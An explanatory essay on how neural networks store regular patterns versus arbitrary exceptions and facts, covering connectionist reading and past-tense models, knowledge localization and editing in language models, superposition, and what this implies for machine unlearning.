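# Memorized facts and learned rules inside neural networks, and what the difference means for unlearning

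## Rules, exceptions and arbitrary facts in a neural network

Neural networks, the programs behind today's language models, learn both patterns and isolated facts from their training data. The patterns cover many cases, such as how English forms its past tense. The facts are ones that no pattern predicts, such as a particular person's date of birth. Cognitive scientists have argued since the 1980s over whether one mechanism can hold both, and the question now matters in practice to anyone who wants to change what a trained language model has learned.

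If a network stores arbitrary facts in small, separate places while rules draw on much of the network, a developer should be able to delete a fact cleanly, but general abilities should be much harder to remove. The LessWrong post *the case for unlearning that removes information from llm* argues that a model that has memorized facts helpful for building biological weapons would be safer without them. It suggests that skills might be removed the same way, since writing Python depends on knowing Python's syntax, which is a body of facts. A commenter objected that networks probably store random facts and skills in different circuitry, so a method that removes one may fail on the other.

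### The parts of a network

A neural network consists of simple units, often called neurons, and connections between them. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. For every input, each unit takes on a value called its activation. To compute a unit's activation, the network multiplies the activation of each unit that feeds into it by the weight on the connection, adds up the results, and applies a simple non-linear function to the sum (one common choice turns every negative sum into zero). Units between the input and the output form hidden layers. Activations change with every input, but the weights stay fixed after training, so anything the network has permanently learned must be in the weights.

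Training sets those weights. The loss measures how far the network's answers are from the right ones. The training procedure computes the gradient, which shows whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss. It then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this process many times. The procedure does not assign facts to particular locations. In *Understanding Normal and Impaired Word Reading*, Plaut, McClelland and colleagues (1996) treat it as a principle that knowledge of one association is spread across many weights, and that the same weights encode many other associations.

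Modern language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a long list of activations for each token. They update these lists layer by layer and then predict the next token. Each layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention moves information between tokens, so in "The Space Needle is in", the activations for the final "in" can include information from "Space Needle". The MLP has a hidden layer and processes each token separately. Much of the research on stored facts focuses on the MLP's weights.

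### From rules to arbitrary facts

English verbs show that the change from rule to arbitrary fact is gradual. *Walk* becomes *walked*, and people easily extend the pattern to verbs they have never heard. *Sleep* becomes *slept*, which changes the vowel but keeps the final /t/ sound of *walked*. *Go* becomes *went*, which a learner could not work out from *go*. Spelling is similar. Rogers and McClelland (2014) point out in *Parallel Distributed Processing at 25* that *pint* does not rhyme with *mint*, *hint* and *print*, although only one of its letters has an unusual sound. *Give* looks as if it should rhyme with *five* but doesn't, though its consonants have their usual sounds.

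Plaut and colleagues call a domain like this quasi-regular, meaning that the relation between inputs and outputs is systematic but has many exceptions. A regularity is a pattern that many cases share, and an exception is a case that departs from the pattern its neighbours follow. Most exceptions depart only in part. In *Rules or Connections in Past-Tense Inflections*, McClelland and Patterson examined a list of 181 irregular English verbs and found that 59% have past tenses ending in /d/ or /t/, as regular verbs do. Nearly all the others, such as *sing* and *sang*, keep their consonants and change only the vowel. By this count, 177 of the 181 verbs are partly regular, all except *be*, *go* and their derivatives. Rogers and McClelland consider even *went* partly regular, because it ends in /t/, like *sent* and *bent*.

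*Quasiregularity and Its Discontents* (Seidenberg and Plaut, 2014) uses the verb *make* to show that an irregular form can partly follow the regular pattern. Its past tense is *made* rather than something unrelated like "glorp", and if English had a verb "to may", its regular past tense would sound like *made*. Nobody has a principled way of deciding how odd a verb must be before it counts as irregular.

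The contents of a language model run along the same continuum. A grammatical rule such as the English *-ing* form, which has no exceptions, is near the regular end. A sum such as 47 + 38 is there too, because anyone who can add can work it out without having seen it before. Capital cities are further along. Some are easy to guess from the country's name, such as Tunis for Tunisia and Algiers for Algeria, but nothing about Australia suggests Canberra. A birth date is close to the far end, because other knowledge about a person may narrow down the century but hardly ever the day. An arbitrary fact is an association of this kind, which nobody can work out from other knowledge. A passage that a model recites word for word is a mixture, since many of its words are predictable from grammar and sense and the rest have to be memorized.

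This ordering describes the material, and a network may handle the material differently. A model may add 47 and 38, or it may have stored the answer from a page of worked sums, and it outputs 85 either way. We can tell the two apart by testing new sums, because a network that has learned the rule gets sums right that were never in its training data.

### Two accounts of the past tense

Steven Pinker and his colleagues hold that regular and irregular verbs depend on two mechanisms. In *Words and Rules*, Pinker attributes the arbitrary pairing of sound and meaning in words to associative memory, and grammar to rules that manipulate symbols. On this theory, a speaker who needs a past tense checks the lexicon, a mental dictionary. A stored form such as *went* blocks the rule. If there is no stored form, the rule adds *-ed* to any verb, regardless of its sound or meaning. The theory accounts well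 for why people easily turn an invented verb like *ploamph* into *ploamphed*, though it resembles no verb they know. Pinker also holds that the lexicon works partly like a network, in which similar words influence one another. This explains why a child who knows *sang* and *rang* may say *brang*.

The rival account is a single associative network, with no rule and no dictionary. Rumelhart and McClelland's 1986 *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* described a model that took in the sounds of a verb's stem and produced the sounds of its past tense, using the same weights for every verb. As McClelland and Patterson explain it, regular verbs build up connections that copy the stem and add /d/ or /t/. The verb *keep* uses those connections too, along with others that respond to an "ee" before a final /p/ and adjust the vowel, as they do for *creep* and *sleep*. The model could inflect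 verbs it had never met, but it made errors such as *toureder* for the past tense of *tour*, which critics took as a sign that the whole approach was unsound. Later networks, whose hidden layers can treat an exception separately without losing the pattern, fixed many of these faults. Seidenberg and Plaut, who work in the network tradition, concede that it is unclear who "won". They add that regular and irregular verbs seldom differ as sharply as two independent mechanisms would predict, and that the evidence from brain-damaged patients is disputed.

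The debate was about people, whereas a language model is a single network with no built-in dictionary, although training might still produce a division of labour inside it. If exceptions had a separate store, one could empty it and leave the rule intact, but if they share weights with the rule, removing *slept* means altering connections that also serve *walked*. Some exceptions share less than others. McClelland and Patterson note that *went* and the few verbs like it make no use of the connections that produce the regular past tense. By the same reasoning, a birth date could share very little with the rest of a network's knowledge and be removable without damaging it, even if the network has no special compartment for dates.

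### Three meanings of "localized"

Knowledge is localized when it depends on a small part of a network. Researchers test for localization by reading the knowledge out, by intervening while the network runs, or by editing its weights. Success with one method does not guarantee success with another.

Reading out usually involves a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property of the text from the model's activations. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) used probes limited to a few neurons. Typically between one and five neurons stood out for a given property, but the rest of the top fifty still predicted it well. A successful probe therefore shows that the information is available in one place, but it may be available elsewhere too, and the model may not use it. Researchers can test whether the model uses it by intervening, which means changing activations during a run and checking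 whether the answer changes. Editing changes the model's weights, so the change lasts.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found a case in which intervening and editing locate facts in different places. They used causal tracing to locate 652 facts that GPT-J, a language model with six billion weights, completes correctly. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923, and adding random noise to the building's name cuts this to 0.001. The researchers then copy the activations of a few neighbouring layers from the run without noise into the noisy run. The more of the lost probability these layers restore, the more information about the fact they hold.

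They edited each fact with ROME, a method that makes a small change to one weight matrix in one MLP layer to make the model give a chosen false answer. If tracing showed where to edit, a fact that traces strongly to a layer should be easier to overwrite there. At layer 6, the default for this model, the correlation between tracing strength and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised that to 94.8%.

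These percentages call for some caution, partly because edits achieved, on average, more than 96% of the possible change at every layer tested except the last. That left little variation for tracing to explain. Still, success at nearly every layer is a reason to doubt that a successful edit proves the fact was stored where the edit was made.

Other ways of locating facts in a network may be more useful for editing them. *Mechanistic Unlearning* compared several and found that edits confined to the components that look up facts held up better against reworded questions and later retraining than the alternatives.

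### Neurons and directions

Whether knowledge looks localized also depends on the units in which one counts. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give a miniature example. A network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, has to answer "true" only when both are 1. Its two hidden units hold the inputs after a rotation by 20 degrees:

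h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8, which is correct for all four possible inputs. But neither hidden unit represents either input. Suppose we copy h₁ from a run on (1, 1), where it is 0.60, into a run on (0, 1), where h₂ is 0.94. If the first unit represented the first input, the network should now behave as though both inputs were 1. Instead, the sum is only 1.54, so the network answers "false".

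The combination 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂ equals x₁, apart from rounding. Copying this combination from one run to the other, while leaving the rest unchanged, makes the network correctly answer "true". The first input therefore has its own direction, a weighted combination of units, which an investigator who looked at one neuron at a time would have missed.

Using directions in this way could let a large network represent more features than it has neurons. GPT-3 has about five million neurons and, as *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* points out, probably has some knowledge of more people than that, so it cannot have a separate neuron for each person. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks on artificial data and showed that they can represent more features than they have dimensions. Five features, for instance, fitted into two dimensions by pointing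 to the corners of a pentagon. With n neurons, only n directions can be exactly at right angles to each other, but the number that can be nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n. Because these directions overlap slightly, each active feature looks like faint activity in others, but this interference is tolerable when few features are active at once. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far their results carry over to real networks. They also explain why single neurons sometimes do mean something. Inside an MLP, the non-linear function acts on each neuron separately, which encourages features to line up with neurons. Nothing similar encourages this in the activations that pass from one layer to the next.

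Researchers can find a compact set of directions in a network without knowing what information it holds. Geiger and colleagues studied a language model that judged whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word, as "mammal" follows from "dog". When they intervened on one part of the representation, it behaved exactly like the relation between the two words, but closer analysis showed that it held the two words' identities side by side. In another network, which they had trained to judge whether pairs of items were the same, the corresponding representation held the relation itself and did not break down into the individual items. This difference is similar to the one between a list of cases and a rule, and the success of the intervention alone did not reveal it.

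A change to a weight matrix can also be measured by the number of directions it involves. ROME's change is "rank-one", which means that two lists of numbers describe it completely. Multiplying them out may alter every weight in the matrix, but the change involves only one direction, the minimum for any edit.

### Editing, unlearning and relearning

Knowledge editing changes what a trained model says about one fact by making a small, targeted change to its weights. Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer has a chosen body of knowledge or ability. Developers specify a forget set, the examples whose influence they want to remove, and a retain set, the examples on which behaviour should stay the same. Many methods raise the loss on the forget set while keeping it low on the retain set. Relearning is the return of removed knowledge when someone trains the model further.

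Relearning tests whether unlearning removed knowledge from a model's weights. Researchers retrain the model on some of the facts it was meant to forget, then ask it about the others. If the facts are independent of one another, the retraining cannot have taught the held-out ones, so any that return must have survived in the weights. This return is called held-out recovery. *the case for unlearning that removes information from llm* reports the test on four datasets. Three covered material the models had learned in their original training, and on these no unlearning method came close to halving accuracy on the held-out facts after retraining. The fourth consisted of random pairs of names and birthdays that the researchers had taught the model by fine-tuning, a short round of extra training. After they corrected an error in the data, the held-out birthdays did not return.

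One commenter proposed that arbitrariness was the cause: random birthdays have nothing in common, so the model must store each one separately, and retraining on some cannot restore the rest. The person who replied found this plausible but doubted it, because questions about exact years also seem largely unconnected, yet the model did recover those answers. They gave more weight to evidence that fine-tuning is shallow and easy to reverse. Because the birthdays were both arbitrary and recently learned, the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

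## How one network stores a rule and its exceptions

Reading English aloud requires both generalizing to new words and remembering exceptions, which seem to conflict. Someone who can read *mint*, *hint* and *print* can also read the invented word *rint*, but has to avoid reading *pint* the same way. In "dual-route" theories of reading, which resemble Pinker's account of verbs, letter-to-sound rules handle regular and new words, and a mental dictionary supplies the exceptions. Plaut and colleagues built a single network that does both jobs with the same weights.

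### A network that reads aloud

The network takes the spelling of a one-syllable word and produces its pronunciation. It has 105 input units, one for each grapheme (a letter, or a group of letters such as TH or OO that can stand for one sound). These feed 100 hidden units, which feed 61 output units, nearly all of which stand for single speech sounds. Every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next, giving about 17,000 weights.

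Spelling and sound each have three parts: the onset (the consonants before the vowel), the vowel, and the coda (the consonants after it). *School* turns on S, C, H and CH in the onset, O and OO in the vowel, and L in the coda. The researchers read the network's answer by taking the most active vowel and the consonants with activations above 0.5. The order of the consonants is almost always clear because English allows so few orders. For example, if a word begins with the sounds /s/, /t/ and /r/, they can only come in the order "str".

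This choice of units matters because how much a network shares between cases depends partly on how its designers present the cases to it. In 1989 Seidenberg and McClelland published a network whose units stood for groups of three neighbouring letters. *Log*, *glad* and *split* all contain an L that sounds the same, but they share no such group, so the network had to learn the sound of L separately for each. It learned 97.3% of its training words, but on two lists of invented words it scored only 59% and 51%, where skilled readers scored 94% and 89%. This is what one would expect of a network that had more or less memorized a dictionary. In the newer network, the same unit represents the L in all three words, so anything the network learns about L in one word carries over to the others.

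Plaut and colleagues trained the network on 2,998 words, giving common words more influence on the weights than rare ones. After 300 passes through the list, it pronounced every word correctly, giving one of the two accepted pronunciations for the 13 spellings that have two, such as *lead*. It also read invented words about as well as people do. For those modelled on consistent words, such as *hean* from *dean*, it followed the pronunciation rules 97.7% of the time, compared with 93.8% for people. For those modelled on exceptions, such as *heaf* from *deaf*, it followed them 72.1% of the time, compared with 78.3% for people.

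In the second group, most of the network's departures from the rules were reasonable. It read *grook* to rhyme with *took*, although OO usually sounds as it does in *boot*. Of the 12 training words that end in *-ook*, all but *spook* rhyme with *took*. Every such departure in this group matched the pronunciation of some real word with the same ending. The network had learned patterns of several sizes, and a pattern that covers eleven words is hard to classify as either a rule or a set of exceptions.

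### Frequency, friends and enemies

To explain why some words are harder than others, Plaut and colleagues analysed a simpler network with no hidden layer. Its input units are either 1 or 0, and its output units should be either +1 or −1. It learns by the Hebbian rule, under which each training word changes the weight between an input unit and an output unit by the product of their two values, multiplied by a small constant, ε. If all the weights start at zero, each one ends up as the sum of the changes that all the training words have made to it. Substituting these sums into the formula for the output gives the frequency-consistency equation:

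output for word *t* = σ( ε × Σ F(*p*) × s(*p*) × O(*p*, *t*) )

The sum runs over every training word *p*. F(*p*) is how often the word occurs in training, and s(*p*) is its correct output, +1 or −1. O(*p*, *t*) is the overlap between the spellings of *p* and *t*, here the number of letters they share. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any sum into a number between −1 and +1.

Each word's influence on another therefore depends on its frequency, on how similar the two spellings are, and on whether the two words need the same output. Words that need the same output are friends, and words that need the opposite output are enemies. If we count support for the right answer as positive, the sum becomes:

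support for *t* = F(*t*) × O(*t*, *t*) + Σ over friends of F × O − Σ over enemies of F × O

Plaut and colleagues illustrate this with ten words: *dint*, *hint*, *lint*, *mint*, *pint*, *tint*, *fine*, *line*, *mine* and *pine*. A single output unit has to be +1 for the vowel of *pine* and −1 for the vowel of *pin*. All ten words are equally frequent, and five training passes at a learning rate (ε) of 0.1 multiply every sum by 0.5. Separate units represent the initial and final T of *tint*.

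| | *mint* | *pint* |
|---|---|---|
| The word itself | 4 | 4 |
| Friends | *dint*, *hint*, *lint*, *tint*: 4 × 3 = 12 | *pine*: 3; *fine*, *line*, *mine*: 3 × 2 = 6 |
| Enemies | *pint*, *mine*: 2 × 3 = 6; *fine*, *line*, *pine*: 3 × 2 = 6 | *dint*, *hint*, *lint*, *mint*, *tint*: 5 × 3 = 15 |
| Support | 4 + 12 − 12 = 4 | 4 + 9 − 15 = −2 |
| Multiplied by 0.5 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| Output, if +1 is correct | 0.76 | −0.46 |

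The network gets *mint* right and *pint* wrong. If *pint* were twice as common, its own contribution would rise from 4 to 8 and its output would become 0.46, which has the right sign. But because *pint* is an enemy of *mint*, the output for *mint* would fall from 0.76 to 0.24. With this learning rule, strengthening an exception always weakens the output for its neighbours.

The equation also accounts for the well-known finding that people are slower to read exceptions aloud than regular words, mainly when the words are rare. Suppose that a word has ten neighbours, each with a frequency of 1 and three-quarters of its spelling in common with the word, and that ε is 0.2. If nine of the ten are enemies, raising the word's own frequency from 1 to 20 raises its output from −0.46 to 0.89. If all ten are friends, the output is already 0.69 at a frequency of 1, and the same increase raises it only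 to 0.99. Because the S-shaped curve flattens near its ends, a word that already has enough support from either its own frequency or its neighbours gains little from the other.

The Hebbian rule never learns *pint*, however long training continues, because further passes multiply the influence of friends and enemies equally. An error-correcting rule makes larger changes where the remaining error is larger. After 20 passes, its output for *pint* is 0.41, which has the right sign but is still the weakest of the ten. The improvement comes largely from the weight from the letter P, which is 2.37 under this rule and 1.00 under the Hebbian one.

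That solution works for these ten words but not for English as a whole. It would make the network read *pin* as *pine*, since P, I and N together give a positive sum. *Pint* is unusual because of its combination of letters, and a network without a hidden layer can only add up the effects of separate letters. A hidden unit can respond to I when P comes before it and NT comes after it. The equation is still a rough guide to networks with hidden layers, but overlap now means similarity between patterns of hidden activation. Training can change those patterns so that *pint* and *mint* overlap less than their spellings do.

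This takes time, because units tend to respond similarly to similar inputs. A hidden unit that responds to *pint* usually also responds a little to *mint*, so some interference remains. When Plaut and colleagues retrained the full network with words weighted by their frequencies in English, it still mispronounced seven words after 1,300 passes, among them *beau*, *cache*, *tsar* and *yeah*. All seven have unusual spellings and were very rare in the word counts used for the weighting.

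### Regular words have reusable parts

These calculations explain why exceptions are difficult, but they don't show how a network that has learned *pint* can still read *rint*. Plaut and McClelland (1993) investigated this in *Generalization with Componential Attractors*, using a network whose hidden units and sound units send signals back and forth among themselves. Their activations change gradually until they settle into a stable pattern, called an attractor. The starting patterns that settle into a given attractor form its basin. Training turns each word's pronunciation into an attractor, which might be expected to make new words especially hard to read, because an invented word like *mave* could fall into the basin of *gave*, *move* or *make*.

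That seldom happened. The network learned all but 10 of its training words and read invented words about as accurately as people do. To find out why, Plaut and McClelland weakened one part of a word's spelling at a time, lowering the activations of its units until some part of the pronunciation went wrong. The activation at which this happened measures how much the sound depends on those letters. It ranges from 0, where the letters don't matter, to 1, where the sound needs them at full strength. The averages for the vowel sound were as follows.

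| Letters weakened | Vowel sound in regular words | Vowel sound in exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | 0.000 | 0.433 |
| Vowel | 0.439 | 0.492 |
| Coda | 0.031 | 0.428 |

In a regular word, the vowel sound depends almost entirely on the vowel letters. The consonants are just as independent. The researchers could remove a regular word's vowel and coda completely without changing the sound of its onset. Plaut and McClelland call such attractors componential because they consist of separate parts that can recombine. Once the network has learned the onsets and vowels of *no* and *by*, it also has stable patterns for *ny* and *bo*, which it has never seen. New words settle into such combinations instead of being drawn to the nearest real word.

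The vowel sound in an exception depends about equally on all three parts of the spelling, so weakening the P of *pint* enough would spoil its vowel. But the consonants of exceptions are nearly as independent as those of regular words. Their final sounds had a dependence of 0.503 on the coda and less than 0.05 on anything else. Plaut and colleagues describe *pint* as "three-quarters regular" because the network needs something special only for its vowel.

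In a later version of the network, Plaut and colleagues found that the hidden layer treated regular words and exceptions similarly. They compared how the letters in one part of a word changed the hidden activations when the rest of the word was present with how the same letters changed them on their own. If the hidden code were fully componential, the two changes would be identical and their correlation would be 1. The correlation averaged 0.83 for regular words and 0.80 for exceptions. The difference was statistically reliable, but the two groups overlapped considerably.

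Exceptions have nearly the same kind of hidden code as regular words. The hidden patterns followed spelling more closely than sound, especially for exceptions. Plaut and colleagues suggest that the hidden layer records spelling at several levels at once, from single graphemes to combinations that span the word. The single graphemes produce the usual sounds, and for an exception the larger combinations override the usual vowel at the output.

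### Warping

Kim, Pitt and Myung (2013) offer a general explanation in *How Do PDP Models Learn Quasiregularity?* (PDP, or parallel distributed processing, is the research tradition behind these reading networks). They argue that limited capacity forces a network to form componential codes, and that the network stores exceptions as small, local distortions of those codes.

The reading network has 100 hidden units for 2,998 words, so it cannot reserve a unit for each word. A correspondence such as initial M with the sound /m/ applies to every word that begins that way, including words outside the training list. A network with far more hidden units than words would have less need for shared correspondences, since it could in principle learn each word separately. The shared correspondences leave a small number of errors, such as the vowel of *pint*, which the network has to correct without mispronouncing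 *mint*.

Miller, Dumay and colleagues (2020), in *Context variability promotes generalization in reading aloud*, describe the correction as warping. They reduce the network's many-dimensional mapping from spelling to sound to a flat surface on which similar spellings lie close together. Where neighbouring words share the usual pronunciation, as *mint* and *lint* do, the surface stays flat and that pronunciation extends to new words nearby. To learn *pint*, the network warps a small area steeply, so that a different pronunciation applies almost only there. If several words share an unusual pronunciation, as *give* and *live* do, the warped area is wider and its sides slope more gently, so a new word is more likely to fall inside it.

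The distortion is local in the sense that it changes the network's response to *pint* and very similar spellings, but not to distant ones. We can't infer from this which neurons or weights produce the distortion, and there may be a great many of them. Even in the ten-word network, the pronunciation of *pint* depends on the weights from P, I, N and T, each of which also affects other words. In the full network, Plaut and colleagues found only a slight difference between the hidden codes of regular words and exceptions, and it did not come from a special group of units. Successfully removing an exception would therefore affect only a few inputs, but might require changing many weights.

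Warping predicts that two new words can be learned equally well and still differ in how far their pronunciations spread to similar words. *Generalization from Newly Learned Words Reveals Structural Properties of the Human Reading System* (Armstrong, Dumay, Kim and Pitt, 2017) tested this by teaching college-aged adults and simulated networks new words whose pronunciations were regular, exceptional or somewhere in between. Miller and colleagues, three of whom also worked on that study, report that people's results paralleled the simulations, with pronunciations spreading at different rates even though the new words had been learned equally well.

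Miller and colleagues then asked whether an exceptional pronunciation spreads further when more words have it. They rebuilt the reading network and trained it on the same 2,998 words for 350 passes, by which point it gave the right vowel for 96.2% of them. They then added new words of three types:

- regular words, such as *bint* rhyming with *mint*
- ambiguous words, such as *bive* rhyming with *give*, although *drive* and *hive* have the other vowel
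- exceptions, such as *suff* rhyming with *roof*, which no real word with that ending does

Each unusual ending appeared in one, two or three new words, for instance *suff* alone or *suff*, *chuff* and *vuff* together. The researchers call this dilution because they cut each word's frequency to a half or a third as they added more words, to keep total exposure to the ending constant. After another 350 passes, the network pronounced all the new words correctly at every level of dilution. The researchers then tested it on unseen invented words with the same endings.

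The results matched the account's predictions. Ambiguous pronunciations spread to more untrained words than exceptional ones did, and both spread further when two or three words shared the ending. When the network did not use the new pronunciation, it nearly always used the regular one.

The network sometimes gave the ambiguous pronunciation even before it had seen the new words, so part of the advantage over exceptions was there from the start. The researchers also did not quite keep exposure constant. They weighted the error on each new word by ln(10*D* + 2), where *D* is 1, 1/2 or 1/3 for one, two or three words. The logarithm shrinks more slowly than *D* does, so the total weight on an ending rises from 2.5 for one word to 3.9 for two and 5.0 for three. This additional training, rather than the variety of words, may account for some of the extra spread. It cannot explain the difference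 between ambiguous and exceptional words at the same level of dilution, since both had the same weighting. The experiment measured pronunciations, so the shape of the warped area is inferred from how far they spread.

### Exceptions during training

If exceptions are distortions of a shared code, the network's response to them should change while that code is still forming. In the classic example, many children say *went* correctly at first, then say *goed* for a while, and later return to *went*. Rumelhart and McClelland's 1986 model of the past tense reproduced this U-shaped course, but Seidenberg and Plaut note that the result depended on changing the training data partway through, in ways that did not reflect children's experience.

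Sabatelli (2026), in *The Dynamics of Quasiregular Neural Learning*, looked for the same course of learning in networks whose training data did not change. The task was to learn a curve. For inputs *x* between 0 and 1, the rule gave the output sin(2π*x*). The exceptions were inputs between 0.55 and 0.70, where the correct output was 0.8 higher. Each network had two hidden layers of 128 units and made 1,200 training passes over 256 points, about 15% of them exceptions.

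The rule gives a definite answer even where it doesn't apply, so Sabatelli could measure the offset, which is how far the network's output in the exceptional region lay above that answer. An offset of 0 means the network follows the rule there, and 0.8 means it has learned the exception. Averaged over 20 runs, the offset reached about 0.65 early in training, fell to 0.43 and then climbed towards 0.8. While it was falling, the error on the exceptions grew several times larger and the error on regular points continued to shrink. The network was therefore applying the rule more to the exceptions as it learned the rule better.

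The offset fell furthest from its early peak when exceptions were rare. Sabatelli varied their share of the training points from 2.5% to 40%. The offset fell by about 0.5 at 2.5% and by almost nothing at 40%. Even at 2.5%, it had passed 0.5 before it fell. This agrees with the frequency-consistency equation, in which a word's enemies can outweigh it when its own weight is small.

Two other curves produced the same pattern, and in one of them the offset fell from 0.768 to 0.412. A third curve, with the rule 4(*x* − 0.5)³ + 0.5 sin(4π*x*), did not. Its offset fell by only 0.005, although the exceptional region and the shift of 0.8 were the same. Sabatelli concludes that the structure of the rule matters as well as the rarity of the exceptions, but does not identify which structural property is responsible.

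The height of the curve in the exceptional region may explain the difference. The sine rule averages about −0.70 over the points where Sabatelli measured the offset, so the correct exceptional outputs there average about 0.10. A network that had learned nothing and gave 0 everywhere would already have an offset of 0.70. The two other curves that showed the U-shape are also well below zero in that region. The remaining curve, which showed no U-shape, averages about +0.48 there, so its correct exceptional outputs average about 1.28, and a network that gave 0 everywhere would have an offset of −0.48. So in the three cases where the exceptions seem to be learned early, a network that has learned very little is already close to the right answer, but in the fourth it is not. The early success may therefore come more from the starting point than from learning. This would not explain the later stages,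 when the output did move towards the rule and then away from it again.

These exceptions are also more like the *-ook* words than like unrelated exceptions such as *pint*, because they form one continuous stretch of inputs that all depart from the rule by the same amount.

### What removing an exception would do

In the warping account, an exception is a local departure from a code that regular cases share, and is not stored separately. The tests of this account used small networks. For example, when Plaut and McClelland removed hidden units one at a time, the units that mattered for many exceptions also tended to matter for many invented words.

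Each weight in the ten-word Hebbian network is a simple sum, so we can subtract everything that *pint* contributed and get exactly the network that training on the other nine words would have produced. The output for *pint* then goes from −0.46 to −0.91, so the network reads it more firmly to rhyme with *mint*. The output for *mint* improves from 0.76 to 0.94 because *pint*, which is spelled similarly but has a different vowel sound, no longer counteracts it. The output for *pine* falls from 0.91 to 0.64 because *pint* no longer reinforces the vowel sound they share. Even a perfect removal therefore changes the outputs for other words. A network with hidden units can separate *pint* from its neighbours better, so the side effects should be smaller, though some overlap would remain.

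A network also still gives an answer after an exception is removed, because the regular pronunciation takes over where the warp used to be. A birth date has no regular answer, and people with similar names do not have similar birthdays, so there is no shared code for the date to depart from. Warping explains how a network can store *pint* in the same weights as *mint*, but it gives much less guidance about facts that are unrelated to the facts about similar items.

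## Whether regular and irregular words use separate parts of a network

Plaut and colleagues' reading network stores *pint* and *mint* in the same weights, but its designers gave it only one pathway. Researchers don't know in advance how a brain or a trained language model is laid out, so they damage one part, or measure which parts are active, and compare regular words with irregular ones. Damage in one place can hurt irregular words more even in a network with no separate store for them, so this result alone doesn't show that the damaged part stores irregular words.

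### Patients with opposite problems

When brain damage leaves a patient much worse at one task than at another, neuropsychologists call this a dissociation. Two patients with opposite dissociations form a double dissociation. Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, describes a classic pair of patients with reading problems. KT read all regular and invented words correctly but only 47% of irregular words. WB read 90% of real words but could not read even the simplest invented ones. KT's case alone might only mean that irregular words are harder. Together, the two cases suggest that reading has two components and that each patient had lost a different one.

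Ullman, Corkin and colleagues, including Pinker, made this argument for the past tense in *A neural dissociation within language* (1997). They asked patients for the past tenses of regular verbs (*looked*), irregular verbs (*dug*) and invented verbs (*plagged*). They concluded that the mental dictionary is part of declarative memory, the system for facts and events, which depends on the temporal and parietal lobes, and that grammatical rules depend on a system for skills in the frontal lobes and basal ganglia. If they are right, the brain stores *dug* in the same memory system as facts such as the capital of Australia. McClelland and Patterson describe one of Ullman's patients, who had damage towards the front of the left hemisphere and produced 69% of irregular past tenses correctly, but 20% of regular ones and 5% of invented ones.

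McClelland and Patterson suspect that the choice of verbs influenced this result. The regular past tenses in the test ended in 2.0 consonants on average and the irregular ones in 1.2, so a patient who had trouble pronouncing consonant clusters would do worse on regular verbs even if the rule was intact. The pattern is also absent in some other languages. *Broca's area and inflectional morphology* examined German and Dutch speakers with Broca's aphasia, a disorder that makes speech halting. None had a problem specific to regular forms, and most had more trouble with irregular ones.

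### Inconsistent brain images

Brain imaging seems to offer a more direct test, and many studies have found differences between regular and irregular verbs. *Fronto-temporal brain systems supporting spoken language comprehension*, for example, linked irregular past tenses to left parietal regions that are often active when people process words. But Westermann and Jones (2021) point out in *Origins of Dissociations in the English Past Tense* that the regions differ from study to study. The two-system theory places the regular rule in Broca's area, in the left frontal lobe. One study found this area more active for regular verbs, and another found it equally active for both. The anterior cingulate cortex was more active for regular verbs in one study and for irregular verbs in two others.

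Some of the disagreement may come from the experiments' designs. One early study presented all the regular verbs together, so participants could routinely add *-ed*, which they couldn't do with the irregular verbs. The studies also matched their verbs on different properties. Desai and colleagues, who did the most careful matching, found some regions that were more active for regular verbs, but none when they compared only verbs whose past tenses were equally complex in sound. Several regions remained more active for irregular verbs, which the researchers attributed to the extra attention and memory these verbs require. Joanisse and Seidenberg found no region that was more active for irregular verbs, and in their study *slept* and *burnt* behaved like regular verbs.

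### Damage without separate stores

Bullinaria's simulations show why damage can cause more errors on irregular words even when every word uses the whole network. An output unit gives the right answer if its total input is far enough from zero. Regular words have more friends, so their totals end up further from zero. Random damage shrinks all the totals. Suppose a correct answer needs a total of at least 2.2, and a regular word has a total of 8 and an irregular word has 4. Damage that halves both totals leaves 4 and 2, so the network gets only the irregular word wrong. The error is usually a regularization, such as reading *pint* to rhyme with *mint*, which is also the typical error of patients like KT.

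Frequency protects words in the same way, and it can outweigh regularity. Bullinaria trained a network with 100 hidden units on 200 regular items and 20 irregular ones, and varied the relative frequency of the irregular items. When the irregular items were common enough, they survived damage better than the regular ones. When they were about 30 times as common, light damage destroyed mostly regular items and heavy damage mostly irregular ones. Two copies of the same network with different amounts of damage could therefore show a double dissociation. This required a careful balance between frequency and regularity, but English has a similar trade-off, because irregular words tend to become regular or disappear unless they are common.

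In small networks, chance can also produce either result. Juola and Plunkett (2000), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, found apparent double dissociations in a network with a single route and explained them as the two ends of a bell curve of performance. Bullinaria found that such effects disappeared in larger networks, where no single unit contributes much to any answer. A network may need tens or even hundreds of times as many hidden units as the task requires before the effects disappear.

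Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, damaged a network in two places. Bullinaria describes the network, which learned to get from the spellings of 40 words to their meanings and then to their sounds. Concrete words had more features of meaning than abstract words. Removing connections from the letters to the first hidden layer hurt abstract words more. Removing connections to a group of "clean-up" units, which help the network settle on a meaning, hurt concrete words more. Real patients show the same contrast. One read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete ones, and another read 13% of abstract words and 67% of concrete ones. In the network, both kinds of word used both sets of connections, so neither set was a store for one kind. Abstract words got less help from the clean-up units because they had fewer features.

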